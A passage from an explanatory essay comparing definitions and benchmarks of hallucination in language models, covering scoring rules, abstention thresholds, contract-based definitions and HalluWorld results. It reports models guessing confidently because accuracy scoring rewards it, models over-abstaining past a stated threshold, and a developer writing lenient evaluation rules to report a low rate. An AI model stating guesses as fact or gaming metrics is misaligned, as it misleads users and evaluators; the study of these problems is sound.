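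OpenAI's researchers note that their mathematical result on hallucination rates holds under the rival definition too, but that is because they assume the training data has no errors. Under that assumption, a false claim can't have come from the data, so the Kenya example can't arise. Real training data does contain errors, so it matters which definition a test uses. Bang and colleagues, for instance, don't accept TruthfulQA as a hallucination test, because it looks for misconceptions that models learn from people.

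For someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot, OpenAI's definition seems better. "Kenya" and "Norway" are equally wrong, and a hallucination rate that left out "Kenya" would make the model look more reliable than it is. Bang and colleagues don't deny that "Kenya" is a serious error, and they are right that its cause matters to whoever has to fix it. But HALoGEN shows that an evaluator can record the cause and still call the error a hallucination.

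### When the training data are secret

Bang and colleagues' definition is also hard to apply in practice, because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Ravichander and colleagues ran into this problem. Of the eight models in their package study, only OLMo had public training data. For the Llama and OpenAI models, they searched public collections of web text that might resemble the training data, and they acknowledge that this limits the accuracy of the results.

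Bang and colleagues accept that training data are vast and often secret, but say their tests avoid this problem. They argue that Wikipedia can stand in for the rest of the data because all the major models are trained on it. Developers who know which edition their model was trained on can use that edition instead. For things that don't exist, nobody needs to see the training data to know that the data contain no information about them.

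The reply about nonexistent things is convincing, but the one about Wikipedia is only half convincing. It supports the assumption that a model had the chance to learn the right answer, but it can't show that the model never read the wrong one. If a model repeats a popular myth that Wikipedia corrects, HalluLens will mark the answer as a hallucination, even though it isn't one under HalluLens's own definition. Likewise, a claim that is missing from Wikipedia may have come from somewhere else in the training data, as Bang and colleagues admit when they discuss the 5% of claims that Wikipedia couldn't settle.

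A developer with the full training data could check whether it supports a claim, but the search would be imperfect because a text can imply a claim without stating it. The developer would also have to decide how much support is enough. If any support is enough, a single conspiracy page among billions of documents would keep the answer "Kenya" from counting as a hallucination.

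## The view that a hallucination is a guess stated as fact

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three got it wrong. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare the models to students who guess at a hard exam question instead of admitting they're unsure.

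An evaluator who looks for false claims already counts these answers as hallucinations. If DeepSeek's guess had happened to be right, it would have had no better grounds and would presumably have sounded just as confident. On the view that hallucination is a kind of guessing, that correct answer would also be a hallucination, because the fault is stating something as fact without adequate grounds. A guess presented as uncertain is a lesser fault, or none.

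Counting groundless claims instead of false ones can make a big difference to the number of hallucinations an evaluator finds. If a model guesses at 100 yes-or-no questions it knows nothing about, it will get about 50 right. An evaluator who counts false claims will find about 50 hallucinations, and one who counts groundless claims will find 100.

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods, so they don't hold this view. But they explain why models guess and propose a rule for when a model should answer, and anyone who holds the view needs both.

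### Two labelling rules

To apply this view, a grader has to find out whether the model was guessing, which the answer alone often doesn't reveal. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, avoid this problem by asking about invented things, as HalluLens does. Their 3,000 questions include what country Tedoso Hall is in and what Busu Bobaka does for a living. No model can know the answers, so the right response is to decline, and a judge model labels each response as a refusal or a hallucination. Any specific answer counts as a hallucination. Under the judge's instructions, this includes hedged answers, such as "I am not sure, but his name might be John", and guesses that turn out to be correct. A guess can be correct because some of the invented names are ordinary. For example, one question asks who Emily Brown's father is, and there are surely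 many real Emily Browns.

In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) had people label 17 models' answers to 827 questions in Arabic. The Halluscoring competition's rule that a hesitant wrong answer is only an error comes from their guidelines. "I don't know" also counts as an error, not a hallucination.

Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a little-known novelist. The birthday is 9 October, but the model's training data didn't include it. The table shows how each rule would label four possible answers. Lu and colleagues have two columns because they use a separate rule for questions about real people and things. Under that rule, the judge model receives the stored answer and can also label a response "correct".

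| Answer | Lu and colleagues, invented subjects | Lu and colleagues, real subjects | HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 July." (confident and wrong) | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination |
| "I'm not sure, but it might be 3 July." (hedged and wrong) | hallucination | hallucination | error only |
| "9 October." (lucky and right) | hallucination | correct | no hallucination |
| "I don't know." | refusal | refusal | error only |

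If these four answers were the whole test, the hallucination rate would be 75% under the rule for invented subjects, 50% under the rule for real ones and 25% under HalluScore's rule.

Of the three rules, only the one for invented subjects counts a lucky guess as a hallucination, so only that rule fully follows the guessing view. It's also easy to apply, because the grader only has to check whether the model committed to an answer. When Lu and colleagues checked 200 of the judge model's labels by hand, they agreed with every one. With real subjects, the judge also had to decide whether an answer matched the stored one, and people agreed with its labels on only 83% of a sample of 120.

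But the rule works only because the evaluators know the model has no basis for an answer. If a model gives the right birthday for a real novelist, a grader who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model remembered the date or guessed it. That is presumably why Lu and colleagues accept correct answers about real subjects, and why lucky guesses usually aren't counted as hallucinations outside specially built tests.

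The invented subjects do show how readily models guess. Mistral Large, the largest model in the study, gave a specific answer to 68% of the questions, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 20%. Models also guessed more often about "linear" relations, such as that between a landmark and its country. A relation is linear, roughly, if one simple formula converts the model's internal representation of the subject into its representation of the answer. The correlation between linearity and the rate of guessing ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four main models. Lu and colleagues suggest that plausible answers to questions about linear relations are easier for a model to generate, which makes it less likely to detect that it lacks the information, though they haven't shown that this is the cause.

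### Should hedging excuse a wrong answer?

There is a good case for treating hedged answers more leniently. A user who reads "I'm not sure, but it might be 3 July" has a reason to check the date, unlike one who reads only "3 July". A person who asks a mechanic about a strange noise would usually rather hear "probably the exhaust" than nothing. If an evaluator treats hedged and flat answers alike, the developer has no reason to prefer a model that hedges.

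If hedging always excuses a wrong answer, though, a model can reduce its hallucination rate to zero by starting every answer with "I'm not sure, but". HalluScore still classes hedged wrong answers as errors, but the rates it publishes for each model are hallucination rates. A reader couldn't tell from those rates whether a model had learned more facts or had learned to sound unsure.

HalluScore's rule also doesn't accept every hedge. Alansari and Luqman tell annotators to label an answer a hallucination if it includes a phrase like "many people believe". One of their questions asks how many times a cat can die. The answer "Many people believe that cats have nine lives" is literally true, but the rule counts it as a hallucination, presumably because it repeats a myth without correcting it. So a model may express its own doubt, but it can't avoid the label by attributing a claim to other people.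 That seems reasonable for a myth, but it would be harsh on a model that accurately reports a disagreement among historians.

Alansari and Luqman asked every model to answer briefly and without details, which left little room for expressing doubt, so the exemption may have had less effect than in ordinary conversation. The models' hallucination rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5 to 85% for Noon, a small Arabic model. These rates are high partly because Alansari and Luqman discarded many questions that no more than two of the 17 models had answered wrongly.

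Anyone building a hallucination detector needs to know which rule produced its training labels. *Halluscoring 2026* combined HalluScore with a second Arabic dataset, HalluTruthQA, for two of its four tasks. HalluTruthQA's guidelines count an answer as hallucinated if it contains even one false or unsupported claim, and they don't mention an exemption for hesitation. In the combined data, the same kind of hesitant wrong answer could therefore be labelled as hallucinated in some cases and not in others.

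An evaluator could check whether a model's hedges are accurate instead of deciding whether a hedge excuses an answer. If a model states 70% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 70 should be right. A model that meets this standard at every level of confidence is well calibrated. Humanity's Last Exam, which introduces a set of very hard academic questions, reports each model's calibration error alongside its accuracy.

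Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination. A model that gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence, would have no calibration error. A model that gave only correct answers, each with 0% confidence, would have the worst possible calibration error without ever hallucinating. They add that some users ignore warnings of low confidence, so in many applications it may be better for a model to withhold a doubtful answer than to label it as doubtful.

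### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace models' guessing partly to the early stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and prove a lower bound on the errors that this stage leaves behind. Later stages are supposed to remove those errors but don't fully succeed. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is because most tests penalize models for admitting ignorance.

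On a typical test, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has a probability p of being right, it can expect p points from answering and none from abstaining, so guessing never does worse, however small p is. A model that picks a random date for each of 1,000 unknown birthdays will get two or three right and state about 997 falsehoods, yet it will outscore a model that truthfully says "I don't know" to all 1,000.

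Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests, including SWE-bench, in which models try to fix software bugs. Nine of them gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a response that doesn't help the user would get 3 or 4, while a fair response with some factual errors would get 5 or 6. A model might therefore score higher even on WildBench by making something up than by saying it doesn't know. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by such scores. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests continue to reward guessing.

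They illustrate the problem with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, repeating OpenAI's earlier comparison of two such models on SimpleQA. They ran the test once in the usual way and once with instructions to always make a best guess:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, usual prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, usual prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
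| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the usual prompt, o4-mini again had the higher accuracy, but when both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. GPT-5-mini's accuracy had been lower because it declined questions on which o4-mini guessed, not because it had less knowledge.

The same figures show that GPT-5-mini was usually right to decline. Telling it to guess cut the share of non-answers by about 62 percentage points but raised the share of right answers by only about 6. If its other answers stayed much the same, fewer than one in ten of the added guesses were correct.

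### How sure a model should be before it answers

The old remedy, which many school exams have used, is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that answers with probability p of being right expects to score p − (1 − p)L. Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

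The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is greater than the threshold t. If L is 1, the threshold is 1/2, or 50%. If L is 3, it's 3/4, or 75%, and if L is 9, it's 9/10, or 90%. Here is what this means for a model that has an 80% chance of being right:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | answer |
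| 1 | 50% | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | answer |
| 9 | 90% | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 | abstain |

An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t points for abstaining. If t is 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their experiment because they think it's easier to understand.

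The threshold also gives a fairly precise meaning to "adequate grounds", which the guessing view otherwise leaves vague. An 80% chance of being right is adequate when a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not when it does nine times as much. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. The same answer, given with the same confidence, could therefore be a reasonable attempt in one setting and a reckless guess in another.

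A model that follows the rule perfectly will still give some false answers. If it answers 100 questions with an 80% chance of being right on each, about 20 answers will be wrong. An evaluator who counts every falsehood as a hallucination will find about 20, while one who counts only guesses will find none if the threshold was 75%. The choice of definition affects how to read OpenAI's claim that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. If every falsehood counts, a model can avoid all hallucinations only by abstaining whenever there is any real chance of error, but if only guesses count, it can answer whenever its confidence is above the threshold.

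### An experiment with open rubrics

Some evaluators already penalize wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model about the penalty. They call a question "open rubric" if it makes clear to the model how errors and abstentions will be scored. Without that information, a model can't know how cautious to be. For instance, Anthropic has reported a "net score" that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. Under ordinary accuracy, it should answer however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues also want evaluators to add scoring instructions to the main tests that developers already compete on, instead of creating more specialist tests.

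To find out whether this would change developers' incentives, they ran an experiment on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice and judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained.

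The safeguard makes sense because guesses tend to vary. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. But the safeguard doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake twice.

The table shows each model's average score without the safeguard and then with it. For the second and third columns of scores, the prompt included an explanation of how the scoring worked.

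| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told to always guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard made every model look worse on ordinary accuracy but better with open rubrics. It also helped at penalties of 3 and 9.

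Kalai and colleagues also calculated what the first set of answers would score with a penalty of 1, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. With the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52, so its wrong answers must have fallen from about 28% of all questions to about 9%. Its right answers fell by 10 points, and accuracy reflects only that loss, not the larger drop in errors. The remaining errors were mostly mistakes that Gemini made consistently.

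Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a cautious model such as Claude Opus 4.5. Judging by its scores, it declined about a third of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, and its accuracy was 12 points below GPT-5's. When both models were told to always guess, the gap shrank to 4 points.

The gains in the middle column are less impressive than they look. A model told to always guess gets no benefit from abstaining, so for that condition Kalai and colleagues replaced the safeguard with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers. Choosing between two answers is, unsurprisingly, slightly more accurate than giving one, and it takes more computing. The penalized scores improved even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. So the experiment gives good evidence that scoring by ordinary accuracy discourages a useful safeguard, but a good part of the remedy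 comes from penalizing errors, whether or not the model is told about the penalty.

The models also didn't adjust their behaviour enough. With one exception, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their approach. First, users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so a test that doesn't state a threshold is closer to real use. Such a test could also check whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be, though they think that is hard to score. Second, dividing answers into correct, wrong and abstained leaves out hedged language such as "I would guess". They would like evaluators to adapt existing tests to cover it. Under their scoring, the answer "It might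 be 3 July" gets full credit if it is right and the full penalty if it is wrong, unless the grader treats it as an abstention.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Open rubrics are useful only if models can act on them, and later evidence on this is mixed. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposal on small open models, using the wording from Kalai and colleagues' experiment. The main set consisted of 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they answered short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of trivia questions. Moon also tried adding one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average shares of questions on which the models abstained:

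| | No threshold stated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a huge effect, and the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, though they should have abstained more. One version of OLMo 3 was inconsistent on 40% of the questions, for example declining a question at one threshold and then answering it at a stricter one. A model that follows the rule would do that only if the stated threshold changed its estimate of its chance of being right.

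Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But Moon found the same pattern in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the added line. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

To test whether the models ignored the threshold because they didn't know how likely they were to be right, Moon showed them their own answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 main versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but when they had to judge their own chances, they too barely changed how often they abstained.

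Moon had more success with a program outside the model that controls when to abstain. The program prompts the model to judge whether its answer is right, uses questions with known answers to convert the response into a realistic probability, and passes on the answer only if that probability is above the threshold. It let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, it scored clearly better than the "I abstain" line. But the conversion didn't always work on new questions. When Moon set it up with TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than always abstaining.

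Training helped only partly, and what the model learned depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. After Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain according to the threshold, the model answered 1% of questions when the threshold was 75%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered to more than 93%.

These results come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and some other models do respond to a threshold. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, abstained more when its confidence was lower and when the stated threshold was higher. It gave its own confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold. When no threshold was stated, it answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. If that figure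 is an accurate probability, Gemma behaved as though the penalty for a wrong answer was about 0.6 times the reward for a right one.

Other models are too cautious. Moon cites a test by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions, although its instructions set a threshold of only 10%. A high abstention rate therefore isn't evidence that a model accurately estimates its chances of being right. An evaluator also has to check whether the rate changes with the threshold and which questions the model declines to answer.

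Even counting abstentions takes some judgement. A reply may explain why a question is difficult without committing to an answer or using the words "I don't know". Moon's main grader, a judge model, counted such replies as abstentions. A second grader, an ordinary program, looked for a phrase of refusal in the first sentence. For one model, the judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%. On a sample of 240 replies labelled by hand, the judge agreed with the labels 97% of the time and the program 84%, so the judge was probably closer to the truth. An evaluator who relied on the program would treat most of those evasive replies as attempted answers and mark nearly all of them wrong.

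## The view that hallucination depends on a stated contract

On the fourth view, whether an answer contains a hallucination depends on the rules for judging it, and a hallucination rate means little until the evaluator states those rules. Abstention rates have the same problem. Moon's two graders disagreed about how often one model had abstained because they used different rules for recognizing an abstention. While the other three views each recommend a rule, this one only requires the evaluator to write one down, so someone who holds it can check summaries against their sources and trivia answers against the facts.

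Two papers from 2026 turn this idea into a formal definition, but they differ on what the evaluator has to write down.

### A language, a grader and a deadline

*Definability, Compression, and Truth in a Layered Account of Computation* (2026), a July preprint on the theory of computation, defines hallucination for a single run of a model, which is one occasion on which it takes an input and produces an output. The definition is relative to a contract, written with the Greek letter kappa (no relation to Cohen's kappa):

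$$\kappa = (L_\kappa, \mathrm{Eval}_\kappa, \mathrm{win}_\kappa)$$

$L_\kappa$ is the contract's language, the set of statements that can be graded. $\mathrm{Eval}_\kappa$ is an evaluator outside the model, and $\mathrm{win}_\kappa$ is a fixed decision window. A run hallucinates under the contract if it asserts a statement in $L_\kappa$ that the evaluator grades false within the window. The paper's main theorem relies on the evaluator being separate from the model. It states that no program can always determine, from a record of a run's internal activity alone, whether the run hallucinated.

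This definition gives the evaluator a lot of power. In the invented example from the first section, a judge model flagged ten claims that a careful human had passed, and we called those flags false positives. Under a contract that names the judge model as the evaluator, the ten claims are hallucinations. To call the flags mistakes, we have to compare the judge's verdicts with the human's, under a different contract that names the human as the evaluator.

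The three parts don't include a separate rule for claims the evaluator hasn't decided when the window closes, so whoever writes the contract has to add one. Suppose an evaluator marks 10 claims out of 100 as false, passes 70 and runs out of time on the other 20. The hallucination rate is 10% if undecided claims pass, 30% if they fail and 12.5% if the evaluator leaves them out of the total.

Other researchers don't appear to have adopted this definition. Its first two parts are familiar, since any test of hallucination needs statements to grade and something to grade them with, but the deadline is more unusual.

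### One answer under four contracts

An invented example shows how much each part matters. At noon on a Tuesday, someone asks a chatbot whether the Mill Lane bridge has reopened after repairs. It answers, "The Mill Lane bridge is open. It probably reopened on Saturday." The council's web page lists the bridge as having reopened on Sunday, but the repairs have overrun and the bridge is still shut. The council doesn't correct the page until Friday.

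The first contract covers only statements without a hedge such as "probably". The grader is a clerk who compares them with the council's page, and the clerk has to give a verdict at one o'clock that afternoon. The clerk therefore checks only the first sentence, finds that it matches the page, and passes the answer. Each of the other contracts changes one part of the first:

| Part changed | New rule | Verdict | Reason |
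|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No hallucination | The page lists the bridge as open |
| Language | Hedged statements count too | Hallucination | The page gives Sunday, not Saturday |
| Grader | An engineer visits the bridge | Hallucination | The bridge is shut |
| Window | The clerk gives the verdict a week later | Hallucination | The corrected page shows that the bridge was shut on Tuesday |

The answer and the state of the bridge are the same in every row, but the contracts aren't equally useful. A driver would want the engineer's verdict. A developer checking whether the chatbot reads council pages accurately would be better off with the clerk's verdict on Tuesday, because the council caused the mistake about the bridge being open. The wider language covers an error that the first contract leaves out, though few drivers would care about it.

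### A reference world instead of a grader

Liu and colleagues start from what makes a claim true instead of from who grades it. Their definition has four main components:

- **The reference world model, W,** contains what counts as true for the task. Formally it is a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (such as instructions or logs) and rules about which states and histories can go together. In chess these would be the positions, the moves so far and the rules of the game.
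- **The view function, V,** selects the part of that world relevant to the input, which in their examples is the part the model can see.
- **The conflict policy, P,** settles which source wins when two disagree, for instance that a supplied document overrides the model's memory.
- **The truth function, T,** labels each claim true, false or unknown, given the world, the input and the policy.

If x is the input, y is the model's output and C(y) is the set of claims in that output, then

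$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false for at least one } c \in C(y)$$

The two researchers who disagreed about Sherlock Holmes have chosen different reference worlds, so on this definition they aren't contradicting each other.

In another of the paper's examples, a user writes that Freedonia is on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. A search tool retrieves a Wikipedia passage that describes Freedonia as a fictional country from the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that Freedonia has a population of two million. Here W is the collection of documents plus general knowledge. Under P, retrieved documents override both the model's memory and what the user wrote.

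| Claim | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Freedonia is Freedstadt | false | The passage rules out a real capital |
| Freedstadt is on the eastern coast | false | There is no such city |
| Freedonia has two million people | unknown | No document gives a population |

The answer counts as a hallucination under this definition because one false claim is enough. If the model had given only the population, its answer would not have counted, even though it had presumably made the number up. A grader who followed the strict source-based rule would have failed that answer, and so would one who counts groundless guesses as hallucinations.

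The label "unknown" may not be right, either. Liu and colleagues reason that Freedonia has some population within its fictional world, and nobody knows what it is. But they judge the claim about the capital by the real world, where Freedonia doesn't exist and has no inhabitants. By that standard, the claim about the population is also false. Two careful graders could accept the stated W and P and still disagree, because neither specifies how to treat statements about fiction.

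The definition also covers actions. Liu and colleagues describe an agent (a model that operates software by itself) that has to click "Submit" on a payment page. The page has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent says it will click the Submit button and tries to. This is a hallucination because the action falsely implies that the button exists. If the agent had read the page correctly and then chosen the wrong button, it would have made a planning error instead.

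The definition draws this distinction between kinds of error less clearly than the examples do. Liu and colleagues intend "hallucination" to cover only cases where a model's internal picture of the world is wrong. If a model is aware of its uncertainty but answers confidently because training rewarded it for that, they class the mistake separately, as an incentive error. But their formal definition refers only to the output. If a chatbot invents a false meaning for "PGGB" despite being unsure, its answer meets that definition, whatever the cause. Elsewhere they accept that a model with an excellent internal picture can still hallucinate by being overconfident. The formal definition is easier to use for anyone who can see only the answers.

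### What each definition leaves out

| What an evaluator needs to settle | The contract κ | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which statements to grade | The language, L | C(y), which each test has to specify |
| What to check them against | Left to the evaluator | W |
| What the model could see | No component | V |
| Which source wins a conflict | Left to the evaluator | P |
| Who grades | Eval | No component |
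| When the verdict is due | The window | No component |
| What to do with undecided claims | No separate component | An "unknown" label, which doesn't count |

The definitions differ most in how they treat a grader's mistake. T is a mathematical function, and a person or judge model trying to compute it can misread a document and get the wrong value. Liu and colleagues can therefore describe a grader as wrong about whether an answer contains a hallucination. The contract in *Definability, Compression, and Truth in a Layered Account of Computation* treats the evaluator's verdict as final, which makes the contract easier to apply but harder to criticize on its own terms.

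They also treat time differently. Liu and colleagues recommend a dated reference, such as a particular snapshot of Wikipedia or edition of clinical guidelines. In the bridge example, they could specify Tuesday's or Friday's council page, and the verdict would be the same however long the clerk took. A decision window limits the grader's time but doesn't fix the version of the reference, so a clerk who checks the page early in a week-long window could reach a different verdict from one who checks at the end.

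Although V is one of the four components, it isn't in the final formula. In the paper's Nobel Prize example, the model has no documents, and its false answer still counts as a hallucination. V matters more for explaining a hallucination than for identifying one. If the model had the right document and contradicted it, a better search tool is unlikely to help.

An evaluator could combine the two definitions by stating W and P, then naming the grader and the deadline. Picking out the claims would still leave a lot of room for judgement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hedged and probabilistic claims may need their own rules, and that people can reasonably disagree about which source should take precedence. They apply their checklist to existing tests and find that the tests differ in how much they specify. FavaBench, which labels errors within longer answers, records the retrieved evidence,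 so others can see what the grader relied on. HaluEval, an older collection of hallucinated answers, needs clearer rules for extracting claims and leaves some verdicts ambiguous.

### HalluWorld

One way to avoid arguments about what is true is to test models on artificial worlds. Liu and colleagues did this in HalluWorld, which they published in May 2026. It has three settings:

- **Grid:** 839 questions about 33 levels of a simple game, with rooms, objects, doors, fires and floods. A question might ask how many objects are in a room or what will happen after a certain move.
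- **Chess:** 350 questions of seven types. The positions come from puzzles on the website Lichess, followed by 14 random legal moves so that models can't rely on familiar games.
- **Terminal:** 529 questions based on 110 software-engineering tasks. An agent running GPT-4o-mini had attempted the tasks on a Linux computer, and the tested model reads up to 60,000 characters of the commands and their results before answering.

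The answers have a fixed form, such as a number or "yes", so an ordinary program can grade them without extracting claims or using a judge model. W is the actual state of the game or computer, and V is the description or record that the model receives. Some grid levels contain notice boards that contradict what the model can see, and the explicit conflict policy is to trust the direct observation.

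These are the overall hallucination rates for six of the models:

| Model | Grid | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |
| GLM-5 | 14.3% | 56.9% | 26.3% |

"Thinking" here means the model writes out reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the lowest hallucination rate in every setting, but the order of the others changed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly lower rate than o3 in the grid world, but about twelve times o3's rate in chess. Kimi K2.6, an open model, did better than GPT-4o in two settings and much worse in the third. So a shared definition doesn't give a model a single hallucination rate that holds in every setting.

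Most models did worst on the grid questions that asked them to predict the effects of an action. GPT-5.5 got 25.3% of these wrong, but only 0.4% of those about what was directly visible. Even accurate written notices could distract models. On one grid level, Claude Opus 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 42.0% with an accurate notice board and 28.4% without it. In chess, when the researchers added a one-line summary of the position with two pieces swapped, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, although it still had the correct board.

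The effect of thinking varied too. On the grid questions about cause and effect, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's hallucination rate from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent intermediate steps. At chess, GPT-5.5's overall rate was 48.3% without thinking and 0.3% with it, although the world, the grader and the questions were the same. A contract specifies how to grade an answer, but comparing two rates also requires knowing how much computing the model could use for each. In the terminal tests, thinking models could write up to 16,384 tokens and the others only 256, so those results exaggerate the difference in ability.

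The right answer to some questions is "cannot determine," because the model doesn't have enough information to tell. GPT-5.5 got 0.1% of these questions wrong in the grid world and 23.1% wrong in the terminal. GLM-5's error rates were 0.0% and 33.7%. Recognizing that an answer is missing seems much harder in the terminal's long, messy record than in the tidy grid world.

These questions also depart from the definition that HalluWorld is supposed to apply. Suppose the model hasn't seen the next room and guesses that it contains a key. If the simulation has a key there, the guess is true, and by the formula it can't be a hallucination. But HalluWorld requires the model to abstain, so it would presumably count the guess as a hallucination either way. For this category, the test is closer to the view that a hallucination is a guess stated as fact.

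HalluWorld's facts aren't all equally reliable. In the grid and chess settings, a program works out the answers from the rules. In the terminal setting, GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and answers from records of how the files had changed, and the researchers kept the questions that GPT-5.4 itself rated as fully answerable and difficult. The grading is mechanical, but an error by GPT-5.4 would become part of the answer key.

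### Three reasons to think the definition unnecessary

Liu and colleagues respond to three groups who might see no need for a reference world. The first group is researchers who think hallucination is mainly a matter of calibration. Liu and colleagues cite work by OpenAI's researchers on how tests reward guessing, and reply with the example of an agent whose internal picture of a web page leaves out the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent would avoid a false claim by admitting that it doesn't know how to continue, but it still couldn't complete the task.

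This shows that an agent needs more than calibration to be useful. Calibration could still be the right remedy for hallucination, because the cautious agent hasn't hallucinated by Liu and colleagues' own definition.

Liu and colleagues disagree with those who think that models hallucinate because they can't get the right information, and that better search or memory will solve the problem. They accept that retrieval often helps, and explain this as a change in V. But a model can misread what it retrieves, and some questions require an inference that no document contains, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. Results from HalluWorld support this reply. GPT-4o could see the whole chessboard and still got 51.3% of the questions about the current position wrong.

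The last group, engineers, doubts that a common definition is useful, since summarizers, question-answering systems and agents need different fixes. Liu and colleagues answer that a shared framework helps predict where a fix will work. For instance, retrieving documents should reduce errors about facts in those documents but do little for errors about the current state of a running program. That is plausible, but an engineer could probably have predicted it without the formal definition. A prediction that engineers didn't expect would be more useful, and HalluWorld lets researchers look for one by changing only V or P.

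### Can an evaluator define hallucinations away?

The most serious objection is that a relative definition lets an evaluator get any result. A developer that wants a low hallucination rate could write a contract that covers only easy statements, use a lenient judge model, and pass every claim that the judge doesn't reject within a second. It could also use its own marketing material as the reference world. If hallucination is always relative to a contract, it seems nobody could call the resulting rate of 0% wrong.

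Liu and colleagues reply that evaluators already make these choices, usually without stating them. For example, HalluScore exempts hesitant answers, and this affects its published rates whether or not anyone calls the exemption part of a contract. Once the rule is public, readers can see that hedging lowers the rate and take that into account.

One can also judge a contract by how well it serves its purpose. A builder who could write the building code could make any house pass inspection, and the sensible response would be to criticize the code. Likewise, if a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe doses, a contract that excludes numbers or relies on ten-year-old guidelines is a bad one, even if the grader follows it perfectly. A contract that checks answers only against the supplied document may suit a tool that summarizes patients' records but not one that answers their questions.

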